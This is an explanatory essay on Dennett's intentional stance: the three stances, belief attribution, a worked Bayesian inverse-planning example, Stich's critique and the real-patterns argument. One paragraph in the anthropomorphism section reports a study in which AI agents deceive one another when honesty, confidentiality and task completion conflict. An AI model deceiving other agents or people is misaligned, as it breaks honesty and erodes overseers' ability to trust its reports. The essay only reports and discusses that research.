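# The intentional stance: predicting behaviour from beliefs and goals, and whether people choose to do it

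## Three ways of predicting what a system will do

The intentional stance is a method of predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals. The name comes from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who taught at Tufts University. People used the method long before it had a name, and they use it on one another all day. For example, if a friend wants coffee and thinks the café is open, we can predict that she will probably walk there. Dennett treated the method as one predictive strategy among several, with its own assumptions that can fail, and asked what it works on besides people. He worked on the idea for most of his career, from a 1971 journal article to the handbook chapter *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007) and beyond.

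*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) starts from an imagined chess game in which a person tries to work out a computer opponent's next move.

Taking the physical stance means predicting a system's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In principle, the player could predict the chess computer's reply this way. Someone who knew the physical state of every part could trace the energy from a key press through the components until a piece of type struck paper and printed the move (the example dates from 1971). Dennett thought that the method would work but that trying it would be pointless, because there would be too many variables for anyone to calculate.

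A player who knows the program can predict the computer's move more easily, by working through the instructions by hand from the current position. The player doesn't need to consider what the machine is made of. This is called taking the design stance, or predicting a system's behaviour by assuming that it does what its makers designed it to do or what evolution shaped it to do. Designs can be described at different levels of detail. One engineer might divide the computer into parts that generate strategies and parts that test their consequences, while another divides it into transistors and switches, but both assume that each part does its job. We also take the design stance when we predict that a typewriter's bell will ring as the carriage nears the margin, or that a tree, which evolution shaped, will grow denser foliage after heavy pruning.

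According to Dennett, the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex to predict this way, even for the people who built them. The player's best hope was to ask what move a good player in the computer's position would make to win. That means working out the most rational move given the computer's goals, its constraints and its information about the state of play. In chess the goals include checkmate, winning pieces and defence, and the constraints are the rules and the starting position. The information may include more than the position on the board. If the player suspects that the computer has a record of their weakness for exchanging knights and bishops, they may predict a different move. Dennett thought it a small step from here to calling the information beliefs and the goals desires, and a player who takes that step has adopted the intentional stance. "Rational" here means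 only well designed for reaching certain goals within certain limits.

### When a stance fails

Predicting from the design or intentional stance takes less work than predicting from the physical stance, but it relies on more assumptions. The design stance assumes that nothing has broken. The intentional stance also assumes that the design is good, so that a chess computer will find the move a good player would find. A loose wire can therefore ruin a prediction from either stance. A blind spot in the program ruins only the prediction from the intentional stance, because someone working through the program's instructions would see the blunder coming.

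*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) uses an alarm clock to show how little the design stance requires and where it fails. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by glancing at the front of it. They don't need to know whether it runs on a spring, a battery or sunlight, or whether it has brass wheels or silicon chips inside. They just assume that it will keep going, keep roughly the right time and ring when the dial indicates. A more exact prediction needs a more detailed description of the design, such as one that mentions the gears but not what they are made of.

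If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the setting on the dial no longer helps predict what it will do, because the clock wasn't designed to work a few degrees above absolute zero. The predictor has to drop to the physical stance and ask what such cold does to metal, oil and batteries. More generally, the design stance covers only designed behaviour, so predictions of malfunction have to come from physics. (Dennett allowed one exception, a product built to fail after a certain time, because the failure is part of its design.) The same limit explains why people who would never calculate a computer's electrical states still sometimes take the physical stance towards it when something simple has gone wrong, such as when it doesn't respond because it is unplugged or full of flood water.

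People drop from the intentional stance to the design stance as well, though they put it off for as long as they can. When someone behaves unexpectedly, observers first revise what they took the person to know. Perhaps she did not hear, or does not speak English. Next they revise what they took her to want, and only then do they doubt that she is rational. Dennett's extreme case is an asylum attendant looking after a patient who compulsively does the opposite of whatever anyone suggests. The attendant has stopped reasoning about what the patient has grounds to do and works instead with the pattern of response he or she has learned. A chess player adjusts in a milder way, starting with a high opinion of the computer and lowering it as flaws appear. If enough flaws appear, the assumption of rationality yields no clear predictions, and the player goes back to asking how the computer works.

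This ordering, with physics at the bottom and rationality at the top, is not strict, because predicting from design can involve assumptions about what a designer wants. People can predict what an alarm clock will do from a glance partly because they know what clocks are for, which means knowing what clockmakers and their customers want. Someone who reasons this way has taken the intentional stance towards the makers before taking the design stance towards the clock. Dennett's "design" also covers functions that have no designer, such as the heart's pumping of blood, and predictions from these involve no such assumptions. A prediction that relies on a designer's purposes, however, may assume more than a prediction from the system's own goals.

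The same person can treat the computer as a rational opponent during a game, as a designed system when rewriting the program, and as a physical object when repairing it. This involves no contradiction, because the stances are not competing accounts of what the computer is.

### What "intentional" means here

The name misleads most newcomers because "intentional" usually means "done on purpose", while in philosophy intentionality is the property of being about something. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, explained that a belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but neither icebergs nor Paris are about anything. Medieval philosophers coined the term from a Latin verb for pointing or aiming, and the philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived it in 1874. Brentano held that every mental phenomenon has an object, since whoever loves must love something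 and whoever judges must affirm or deny something. He also held that nothing physical is about anything in this way, and later writers have often used that claim to argue that the mind cannot be the brain. Dennett and Haugeland reported that most philosophers had not accepted that conclusion.

Intentionality is the property of being about something, and intentions in the everyday sense are only one kind of state that has it. A fear of spiders and a belief about the weather also have it, though nobody holds either on purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry compares the mind to a bow that can shoot arrows at different targets. In 1971, Dennett wrote the philosophical word with a capital I throughout to avoid confusion with the everyday sense.

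Aboutness has two odd features that matter for prediction. First, what a belief or desire is about need not exist. People have believed in Poseidon, and a person can want a two-ton diamond although there has never been one. Second, it matters how the believer thinks of the thing. Dennett and Haugeland asked their readers to suppose that a man named Jones is the Mad Strangler. Anyone who sits next to Jones is then sitting next to the Mad Strangler, but someone who believes that Jones is harmless need not believe that the Mad Strangler is harmless. To predict whether that person will stay in the seat or run, an observer needs to know how that person thinks of Jones, and knowing who Jones really is isn't enough. The chess player likewise asked what information the computer had, including any misinformation.

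### Intentional systems

In his 1971 article, Dennett defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour someone can, at least sometimes, explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Ten years later he gave a stricter and more useful definition, which requires that the intentional stance yield a great many predictions of the system's behaviour and that these predictions be reliable.

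Neither version mentions what the thing is made of or what goes on inside it. Dennett wrote in 1971 that his definition does not imply that a chess computer really has beliefs. Someone who objects to the word can speak of belief-analogues, or of an information store and goal specifications, and will predict the same move by the same reasoning. By 1981 he was defending a much bolder claim, that there is nothing more to being a believer than being an intentional system, and he admitted that his arguments had won few converts. A chess player can use the method without accepting or rejecting that claim.

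According to Dennett, the intentional stance is likely to be useful when there is some reason to think the thing is well designed and the other two stances look impractical. His example is a distant planet whose inhabitants move about, multiply and decay but resemble human beings in no other way. If natural selection has operated there, the creatures will mostly respond to common events in ways that help them survive and reproduce. A visitor who worked out what was dangerous and what was useful to them could start attributing beliefs and desires to them and expect the predictions to be good enough to use.

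### Anthropomorphism and consciousness

Dennett conceded that the visitor to that planet is doing something like anthropomorphism, but called it "conceptually innocent". *On seeing human* (2007), a much-cited psychological account, describes anthropomorphism as a tendency to read humanlike characteristics, motivations, intentions or emotions into the real or imagined behaviour of nonhuman agents. Dennett's visitor assumes only that the creatures take in information and act sensibly in view of it. They might sense the world by radar and never eat, sleep or run, and they need not share any human pleasures or weaknesses.

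The distinction therefore depends on the word "humanlike", which is not always clear enough to settle it. Saying that a chess program wants to protect its queen attributes a goal to it, while saying that it is gloating attributes a human emotion. "It's worried about its queen" could be shorthand for the goal, or the speaker could mean it literally. One way to tell is to ask what else the speaker now expects. The goal supports only predictions about moves, whereas real worry should also show itself in other ways, which a chess program lacks. Definitions do not settle the matter either. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) counts intentions and agency among the humanlike properties that people project, which on a strict reading would include the chess program's goal. Yet it also describes the intentional stance as a practical strategy whose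 user assumes nothing about the real nature of the thing.

Some researchers who study AI agents rely on this separation. *Trilemma* (2026), a study of how such agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, describes the agents as deceiving one another. It defends the word because an observer who infers an agent's goal from the first half of a recorded run can predict the second half far better than one who does not. It makes no claim about the mental states that the same words would denote in a human. It also addresses the complaint that researchers in this area see a behaviour, give it a psychological label and then treat the label as proof of the mental state. The complaint has merit, but the error comes after the prediction, when someone infers a mental state from the label.

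Whether a system is conscious is a separate question. Psychologists who study how people attribute minds often distinguish agency from experience. Theriault and Young (2014) describe agency as the capacity for purposeful, goal-directed action, which is roughly what the intentional stance is concerned with, and experience as the capacity for sensations and feelings such as pain and pleasure. People may credit a robot with complex goals but doubt that it feels much pain, and they readily grant sensations to a baby that can form and carry out few intentions. Dennett deliberately left consciousness and moral responsibility out of his definition of an intentional system. He thought it an advantage that one can decide whether a machine is an intentional system without first deciding whether it is conscious, which is much harder.

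### Two questions

Anyone can take the intentional stance towards anything, but that doesn't show that it predicts well. Astrology is also an easy way to make predictions about people. Dennett remarked that if astrology worked on some people, we could call them astrological systems, and that as far as anyone knows there are none. The intentional stance has a better record than astrology. One question is how well it works and on what sorts of thing. This includes what we can learn from its successes about the thing predicted, and how it compares with an account of the mechanism.

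The other question is whether people adopt the intentional stance because they have judged it useful or find themselves already in it, especially when they have no other way to predict what they are watching. Dennett wrote in 1971 that the decision to adopt the stance is pragmatic, that people can switch stances at will, and that a chess player is always free to refuse it and accept being checkmated. In 1981 he still called the decision free, but other remarks in the same essay are hard to reconcile with that. He described people's use of the stance on one another as habitual and effortless, and suggested that even the cleverest engineers may find it practically impossible to think clearly about a remote-controlled space probe without lapsing into talk of what it wants and believes.

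## How a prediction from beliefs and goals is worked out

In *True Believers*, Dennett set out the method in four steps. The predictor first decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out what beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. The predictor next works out what desires it ought to have. Finally, the predictor works out what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do, and predicts that the thing will do the same.

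The last step is to work out what it would make sense for someone with those beliefs and desires to do. This is quick for a friend who wants coffee and thinks the café is open. It doesn't always give an answer, since several actions may be equally sensible. Most of the effort goes into choosing which beliefs and desires to attribute, because nobody can observe them directly. The predictor starts with what something in that position would sensibly believe and want, and revises this if the evidence calls for it.

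### Rules for attributing beliefs and desires

Dennett's rule for beliefs is to assume that a system believes every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People generally know about things they have spent time around, and we hold to this so firmly that we seldom accept ignorance as an excuse. A man who stood by, wide awake, while someone loaded a gun would need an extraordinary story to convince anyone that he didn't know it was loaded. The relevance condition keeps the list of beliefs manageable. Anyone in a room could work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but hardly anyone does because it rarely matters to them.

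The rule attributes slightly too much, since people forget even important things. It also leaves out false beliefs. According to Dennett, a false belief needs a special explanation of how the agent came to hold it, and that explanation consists mostly of true beliefs. Someone may believe a falsehood he heard from Jones because he correctly believes that Jones said it and that Jones is clever. A man who wrongly believes that there is a snake on the barstool still correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is within a yard of him, and that he seems to see a snake.

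We hesitate to attribute a false belief to someone without a story about how they came to hold it. A stranger in a bar once phoned a biologist Dennett knew and asked him to settle a bet about whether rabbits are birds. The biologist said no, and the man swore and hung up. He had apparently bet that they were, but most of us would want to hear more before concluding that he believed it. Dennett guessed that the basic rule covers more than nine tenths of anyone's beliefs, though he doubted there was an agreed way to count them. A predictor therefore assumes that the agent's beliefs are true unless there is some sign of how it went wrong.

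The predictor works out desires in much the same way as beliefs. The predictor first assumes that the agent has a few basic desires that need no further reason, such as those for survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain. The predictor then adds desires for whatever the agent believes is good for it, and for whatever it believes is the best means to something it already wants. A strange or self-destructive desire needs a special explanation, just as a false belief does. An agent's desires determine which truths are relevant to it, and its beliefs determine what it wants as a means. Because the two sets of rules depend on each other in this way, the predictor starts from the basic desires.

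Speech lets us attribute much more specific beliefs and desires to people. Nobody would guess that a customer wanted a two-egg mushroom omelette, French bread and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy without hearing the order. But speech can also make desires look more precise than they were. A customer who asks for baked beans has no particular number in mind and would be baffled if the waiter asked how many. Dennett thought that people often have to say something more specific than what they want, and that once they have said it, they have an interest in getting exactly that. He warned that this makes it too easy to think of beliefs and desires as sentences stored in the head.

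### What the method predicts well

A typical chess position offers dozens of legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have any merit. A player using the intentional stance often can't predict which of these the opponent will choose, but can rule out the rest. Sometimes one move is clearly better than all the others, and then the prediction is nearly certain.

The predictor's own ability also limits what they can predict. Even if a much stronger opponent always plays the best move, a weak player can't predict that move because they can't work it out. The weak player can still predict with confidence who will win.

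Outside games, too, the method predicts outcomes better than details. Dennett admitted that it can't predict exactly what a stock trader will buy and sell, or the exact words of a politician's speech. It does much better with slightly vaguer predictions, such as that the trader won't buy utilities today or that the politician will side with the unions against his party.

Dennett saw this vagueness as a strength, because a predictor who doesn't need the details can use one prediction to make the next. He asked readers to imagine the US Secretary of State announcing that he was a paid agent of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. Nothing like it had ever happened, yet anyone could predict dozens of its consequences. The President would consult the Cabinet, which would support relieving the Secretary of his duties while investigators looked into his politics and his sanity. A news conference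 would lead to newspaper stories, then editorials about the stories, then letters about the editorials. Dennett argued that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this sequence, however the events were described.

The example is persuasive, but it isn't a test, since nobody counted how many such predictions were right and how many were wrong. The prediction also relies on knowing about cabinets and newspapers. A visitor without that knowledge could assume that everyone in Washington was perfectly rational and still not predict the news conference.

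### Inverse planning

Dennett's rules specify what a predictor should assume but not how confident to be. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) gave a mathematical version that also specifies confidence. Planning produces actions from a goal, so inverse planning works back from actions to the goals and beliefs that would make them rational. Baker and colleagues presented this as a precise form of ideas that Dennett and others had expressed only in words.

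The calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last term is the prior, or how likely each goal seemed before the agent acted. The middle term is how likely the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal. Multiplying the two for each goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the probability of each goal after seeing the actions.

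The assumption of rationality enters through the middle term. In the mazes that Baker and colleagues studied, every move carries a penalty until the agent reaches its goal: 1 for a step along the grid, √2 for a diagonal step, and 1 for standing still. The best plan is therefore the shortest path. The model allows for departures from this plan by making the probability of each move proportional to exp(β × value), where the value of a move is minus the expected total penalty for reaching the goal by way of that move. The agent almost always makes the best move when β is large, and moves at random when β is zero. In between, it makes mistakes, but large ones less often than small ones.

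A simpler case shows how the numbers behave. Suppose that a street has a café at its east end and a bookshop at its west end, and a woman starts walking from the middle. An observer thinks at first that the two destinations are equally likely. If she wants the café, each step has a probability of 0.8 of going east. If she wants the bookshop, that probability is 0.2. After one step east, the probability that she wants the café is

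(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

and after two steps east it is

(0.5 × 0.8²) / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.94

The observer predicts her next step by averaging over both goals. The probability that she will go east again is 0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2, or about 0.76, up from 0.5 before she moved. It can never rise above 0.8, however long the observer watches, because she steps away from her goal a fifth of the time. If her third step is to the west, the probability that she wants the café falls from 0.94 to 0.80.

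### Adding a false belief

Now suppose the café and the bookshop swapped premises overnight, and the woman hasn't heard. Her steps depend on where she thinks the café is, so an observer who knows she hasn't heard will still infer from two steps east that she wants coffee, with a probability of 0.94. An observer who assumes she knows about the swap will infer, with the same probability, that she wants a book.

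Both observers predict that her next step will probably be to the east. When she gets there, one expects her to go in and buy a book, while the other expects her to stop in surprise and turn round.

A third observer, who thinks it equally likely that she has and hasn't heard, learns nothing about her goal from the two steps. She is as likely to take them if she wants coffee and hasn't heard as if she wants a book and has heard, so the probability that she wants coffee stays at 0.5. If this observer then finds out that she was away all week, and so becomes 90% sure that she hasn't heard, the probability rises to about 0.85. An observer can infer a goal from behaviour only by assuming something about beliefs, and under Dennett's rule about exposure, the observer bases that assumption on what she has had a chance to learn.

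Baker and colleagues assumed in the models they tested that the agent's beliefs match its surroundings, so those models don't cover this case. In the same paper, they sketch a broader version in which beliefs depend on what the agent has been able to perceive, but they don't test it.

### How closely the models matched people

Baker and colleagues ran three experiments in which people watched a dot move through a simple maze. They told participants that each dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. In the first experiment, 16 people saw a dot stop partway and rated how likely it was to be heading for each of three marked goals. In the second, another 16 people saw a longer path and then judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people saw one or more complete paths and judged which of two routes the same alien would take from a new starting place.

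The researchers compared these ratings with the predictions of four models. The first assumes that the agent has one fixed goal, the second that the goal can change, and the third that the agent may stop at a subgoal first. The fourth is a rule of thumb that uses only the latest move and takes the agent's goal to be whatever it just moved towards. The table shows the correlation between each model's predictions and people's average judgements, where 1 is a perfect match.

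| Model | Current goal | Earlier goal | New route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Possible subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best model in each experiment matched people's judgements very closely, but in the first experiment the rule of thumb did too. The two give the same answer for most paths, because an agent heading straight for something is also moving towards it. They differ when the latest moves are ambiguous and the earlier ones are not. In some mazes, for example, a wall with a gap in it stood between the dot and goal B. If the dot went around the wall instead of through the gap, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as B, even when the latest moves fitted both equally well. An agent that wanted B would have taken the short cut. The rule of thumb doesn't capture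 this because it uses only the latest move.

The third experiment separates the models much more clearly and is the closest to what Dennett described, because participants had to predict behaviour in a new situation. When a dot kept making a detour through the same spot from different starting places, people inferred that it wanted to visit that spot and predicted that it would do so again. Larger detours made them more confident. The model with one fixed goal always predicted the direct route. The researchers had to extend the changing-goal model and the rule of thumb before either could predict a detour. Even then, both represented a detour as a change of mind and predicted that further changes would happen at random.

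A model with enough subgoals could explain any path, even a random one. Bayes' rule partly prevents this because more complicated goals have lower prior probabilities, so they must explain the path much better than simple ones to be judged more likely. A single wobble in someone's route probably doesn't reflect a subgoal, but stopping at the same shop on the way home every evening probably does.

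These correlations measure how well the models match people's judgements, not how often those judgements are right. The results are good evidence that people reason about goals roughly as the intentional stance requires, at least in small mazes. They don't show that people would have taken the stance unprompted, because the instructions told participants they were watching intelligent beings. The changing-goal model did best in the first two experiments and the subgoal model in the third, so a predictor would still need to know which kind of goal to expect.

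### How rational does the agent have to be?

Dennett's predictor starts by assuming that the agent is perfectly rational, and revises downward as circumstances require. A perfectly rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs and never believes two things that contradict each other. The predictor doesn't have to list infinitely many beliefs, because only the implications that matter to the agent's current situation affect the prediction. Real people are nothing like such an agent. The philosopher Stich (2011) objected in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, that we predict and understand them perfectly well anyway.

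Stich's best-known case is a neighbourhood boy who sells him lemonade and gives him two cents too little in change. Stich thought Dennett was wrong to say that we doubt a person's rationality only as a last resort. His own first thought would be that the boy isn't very good at sums yet, not that he believes a quarter is worth 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

People often explain an action by a mistake in the agent's thinking. An astronaut sends a spacecraft into a spin because he made a slip in a hand calculation, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid that he could see through the window. Both explanations mention his beliefs and make sense, but neither could be true of an agent who believes everything that follows from what it knows. Desires cause a similar problem. Stich described a man with a terrible chocolate allergy who buys and eats a chocolate bar, knowing that he will have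 hives for a week. He also described a man who dislikes heat but spends his holiday in the Nevada desert looking for a spider to add to his collection. The man plainly wants the spider, although it is worth nothing, he doesn't find it pretty, and it would be odd to say that he ought to want it.

Stich proposed that we measure other people against ourselves rather than an ideal. We easily understand mistakes we can imagine making and are baffled by the others. He illustrated this with two factory workers. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to prevent an explosion because nobody had yet proved the theorem that would have shown his data to be alarming. Nobody blames him for missing a logical consequence that nobody else had worked out either. Otto's job is to order an evacuation when a red light flashes. He sees the light, remembers the instruction and is paying attention, but says it never occurred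 to him to give the order. We look for a hidden motive in Otto's case, as Dennett's account predicts, because most of us can't imagine failing that way.

One defence of the ideal standard is that evolution makes creatures approximately rational. Stich replied that natural selection favours useful beliefs, which are sometimes false. An animal that falls ill after one meal may be better off treating all similar food as poisonous, even if most of it is safe. Even where true beliefs are useful, a way of thinking can produce them most of the time without being logically valid. Defining "rational" as whatever natural selection favours would avoid the problem, but the predictor would then need to study the creature's body, habitat and history first. The main attraction of the intentional stance is that it avoids such work. A later article, *Atribución de intencionalidad y racionalidad* (2016), also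 argued that Dennett's way of attributing rationality is circular and that appealing to evolution doesn't solve the problem.

Stich recounted that Dennett was reluctant to lower the standard of rationality to the level people actually reach. Dennett compared building a fixed amount of error into a theory of belief to adding a rule to chess that a game is still legal if it contains no more than a certain number of illegal moves. In later work he agreed that people correct their predictions with a good deal of learned knowledge about how others think and what they want, but he still insisted that this knowledge rests on a framework of what agents ought to believe and do.

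Dennett (1981) replied to Stich in *Making Sense of Ourselves*. He denied that by rationality he meant perfect logical consistency or believing every consequence of one's beliefs. He also discussed the lemonade seller. When someone points out the boy's mistake, we expect him to be surprised and embarrassed, to apologise and to hand over the missing coins. We predict all of this by treating him as a sensible boy who thought he had given the right change and doesn't want to cheat anyone. The mistake itself is harder to describe. Dennett thought there might be no good answer, in terms of beliefs, to whether the boy briefly believed that the subtraction came out two cents lower or that he had picked up different coins. He thought an explanation of the slip would have to describe how the boy does arithmetic, which means leaving the intentional stance.

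Dennett doubted that imagining oneself in another person's place could replace a theory of how agents behave. Someone can imagine being a suspension bridge in a high wind, but what they imagine the bridge doing will depend on what they know about bridges.

Stich was right that in ordinary practice we don't start from perfect rationality and adjust for each mistake someone makes, and that we often predict mistakes in advance. Dennett himself gave the example of a chess player who says that an opponent will forget about a knight once the queen moves. The player is predicting a lapse, but still in the language of belief. Dennett called such predictions loose generalisations about human weakness, which would become predictions from design or physics if anyone worked them out rigorously. He may be right, but people make them successfully without that rigour.

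Dennett was right that we can only make sense of a person's mistake by assuming that the person is otherwise largely sensible. We can't say that the boy gave the wrong change without assuming that he knew what change was and was trying to give it. Dennett's standard also covers more agents than Stich's, because it can apply to an agent whose failings are nothing like our own. Stich accepted that, on his view, ordinary belief attribution would not cover exotic minds. Yet a chess player can predict many of a program's moves by asking what would be good for it to do, even if the player has never made the kinds of mistakes it makes.

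Inverse planning assumes that agents aim at the best action but sometimes miss it. The parameter β sets how reliably they choose the best action, and the researchers pick the value that best fits people's judgements instead of assuming perfect choice. This works well for a walker who occasionally takes a wrong step, but less well for a boy who always forgets to carry the one. Someone who knows how he does sums could predict his mistakes exactly, but in the model they would count as noise.

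## Which things have beliefs, and whether that depends on the observer

Dennett claims that being a believer is nothing more than being an intentional system, and he applies this to particular beliefs too. In his view, someone believes that there is milk in the fridge if the most predictive interpretation of their behaviour includes that belief.

Dennett was trying to combine two views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus. Observers can make good guesses from outside, but the facts are in the person's head, and a thorough enough examination of the brain would settle the matter even if the person refused to talk. On the other view, asking whether people have a certain belief is more like asking whether they have style, and the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett held that belief is perfectly objective, but that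 we can detect it only by trying the intentional stance and seeing how well it predicts behaviour.

The stance works at least a little on a strange variety of things. Trappers reason about what an animal knows and what it wants to avoid. A clam that "believes" it is in danger keeps its shell shut until something "convinces" it that the danger has passed. Dennett advised people in places with late spring storms to plant apple varieties that are cautious about concluding that winter is over. He admitted that such a list mixes serious descriptions with metaphors and even frauds. But he refused to begin by separating the things that really have beliefs from those that are just convenient to describe that way, because he thought sorting them would either never end or end in an arbitrary ruling.

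### The lectern, lightning and the thermostat

Dennett asked his audience to suppose that the lectern in the room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. A rational agent with that belief and desire would stay put, as the lectern does. If this makes the lectern an intentional system, then everything is an intentional system.

The lectern doesn't qualify as a believer because the stance adds no predictive power. Everyone already knew that it would stay where it was, and Dennett chose the belief and the desire to fit. He could equally have said that it wanted to travel but thought the door was locked. By contrast, someone playing chess against a computer doesn't know its next move until they work out what would be a good move for it. The philosopher Mark Richard later argued that this doesn't solve the problem. Dennett replied in *Get Real* (1994)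 that no single success counts for much. We can make any number of predictions about a person, including for situations that have never come up, and most of them will be right, whereas we can only repeat the same prediction about the lectern.

The intentional stance works slightly better for lightning. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. To protect an underground water pump, you give the lightning a better path and make it more obvious. This is useful advice for someone who knows no physics. But lightning has only one goal and never learns anything, so the stance yields few predictions. It can also mislead someone who takes "obvious" literally, and who might then paint the conducting wire bright red. A short rule about electrical conduction gives the same good advice without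 that risk.

Dennett was willing to credit a thermostat with about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off, and want the room to be warmer. But even these descriptions attribute too much to it, because a thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer connected the same control mechanism to different parts, it could regulate the water level in a tank or the speed of a train. At most, the thermostat believes that something is too far one way and that a certain action will correct it.

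Dennett then imagined giving the thermostat an eye that could recognise people huddling and shivering, and an ear so that they could tell it how cold they were. It would know enough geography to conclude that it was probably somewhere cold if it learned that it was in Winnipeg in December. It would also choose the fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the draught-proofing. Each addition gives its internal states more functions and leaves fewer other jobs that the same device could do. Nobody could connect the improved thermostat to a train and expect it to control the speed. If somebody moved it to another building, it would detect the change and adjust. Eventually only one interpretation of its states is practical, although others remain possible in principle. At that point, Dennett was willing to say that it has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in.

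People are much further along the same scale. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that what people there call water has a different chemical composition. Someone from Earth who woke up there wouldn't notice the difference, just as a thermostat can't detect that it is now controlling a tank. But almost anything can replace a thermostat's surroundings, while only a nearly perfect copy of Earth could replace a person's.

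Dennett concluded that there is no magic moment at which a thermostat turns into a real believer. His definition doesn't mention a believer's insides, but the example shows that it still places demands on them, because nothing with the insides of an ordinary thermostat could behave in such varied ways. Many people still feel that it is wrong to talk about what a thermostat thinks. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed that we should speak of beliefs only where doing so unifies episodes that otherwise have nothing in common, which would exclude the thermostat.

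### A being that needs only physics

A householder may find it useful to think of the thermostat as wanting the room warmer, while an engineer who understands the circuit doesn't need to. If the lectern has no beliefs because the stance adds nothing to what we can already predict, then the thermostat seems to have beliefs for the householder but not for the engineer. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar objection about people, and Dennett tried to answer it.

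1. Something is a believer only if treating it as one gives the predictor predictions that they couldn't get in another way.
2. Martians with vastly superior intelligence could predict everything people do from the movements of particles, including the closing figure of the Dow Jones several days ahead.
3. Treating people as believers would therefore add nothing to the Martians' predictions.
4. So people are not believers from the Martians' point of view, and they count as believers only for observers as limited as we are.

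If this is right, our beliefs result from the observer's ignorance. Dennett found it intolerable that the same person could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. Leaving aside quantum physics, he accepted that the Martians could make their predictions, but argued that they would miss something objective.

Suppose a stockbroker phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. The Martians predict every movement of his fingers and every vibration of his vocal cords. But he could have dialled with the other hand, or a colleague could have made the call, and the market would have responded in the same way. Dennett compared this to a car engine, which nobody understands without realising that many different devices could do the spark plug's job in the same socket. Similarly, a Martian who sees only particles doesn't know what the many ways of ordering 500 shares have in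 common.

A Martian could reply that it can calculate the alternatives too, by working out the effects of every possible set of movements and listing those that leave the market unchanged. Dennett later accepted that an unimaginably long list of physical conditions could match any prediction from the intentional stance. But a similar list could cover every possible herbivore, and nobody concludes that herbivores aren't real. Such a list also doesn't explain why the things on it belong together.

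Daniel Dennett illustrated this with a riddle in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995). A wire connects two black boxes. Pressing one button on the first box makes a red light flash on the second, and pressing another makes a green light flash. Each press sends a different long string of ones and zeros down the wire. Scientists who trace the circuits can explain each flash, but not why the first button always produces red. Each box contains a computer with a large store of facts. The first button sends a statement that the first computer treats as true, and the other sends one that it treats as false. The second computer checks each statement against its own store and flashes red for true and green for false. Someone who never thinks of the strings as statements can predict every flash but can't explain this pattern.

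In another example, Dennett imagined a Martian and a human competing to make predictions. They watch Mrs Gardner answer the phone in her kitchen. Her side of the conversation makes it clear that her husband will be home within the hour and is bringing his boss to dinner. She asks him to pick up some wine and drive carefully. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them with a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating, among many other things, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human's success looks like magic to the Martian, who can't see how someone who knew nothing about the junction could know that the man who got out to buy the wine would get back in.

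Dennett admitted that the story has a serious flaw. A Martian who competes against a human already treats that human as someone with beliefs and a desire to win, so it should be able to see other humans the same way. To fix this, he suggested that the human could learn the Martian language and pass as a Martian. A member of his audience also objected that if the Martian had included the human in its calculations, it would have predicted the human's prediction and wouldn't be surprised by it. Dennett replied that the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car and the road had produced a true sentence about them.

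The Martian's bafflement isn't enough to show that anyone has beliefs. A Martian who calculated every bounce of a marble dropped into a bowl might also wonder how we knew it would end up at the bottom. The phone call is different because we can predict much more from it. If one road is closed, Mr Gardner will probably take another. If the wine shop is shut, he may try a supermarket or ring home. If his boss falls ill, he will probably arrive alone. A few beliefs and desires cover all of these cases, while no simple rule about where cars tend to end up does.

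Dennett therefore rejects the first premise. For him, having beliefs depends on whether the pattern exists, not on whether a particular observer needs it. He added that the Martians must have the concept of belief anyway, since beings that theorise and communicate have to treat themselves and one another as believers. This answers Nozick well, but it brings back the problem of the lectern, whose behaviour also fits a pattern of belief and desire. Dennett can no longer exclude the lectern merely because we don't need the stance to predict its behaviour.

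### When a pattern is real

*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) offered a test that doesn't depend on anyone's needs. Dennett had a computer print six pictures, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, the program printed ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on, which produced five black bars. It also added random errors, or noise, at rates that varied between pictures. With 1% noise the bars are almost perfect, and with 50% they have disappeared.

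Listing the colour of all 900 dots in one of these pictures takes 900 bits. Stating the rule for the bars and then listing the exceptions may take fewer. Dennett used the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, under which data are random if no description of them is shorter than the data themselves. On Dennett's account, a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description, whether or not anyone ever thinks of that description.

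Information theory tells us how much shorter the message can be. If each dot has a probability *p* of being wrong, the shortest possible list of exceptions takes, on average, 900 × H(*p*) bits, where

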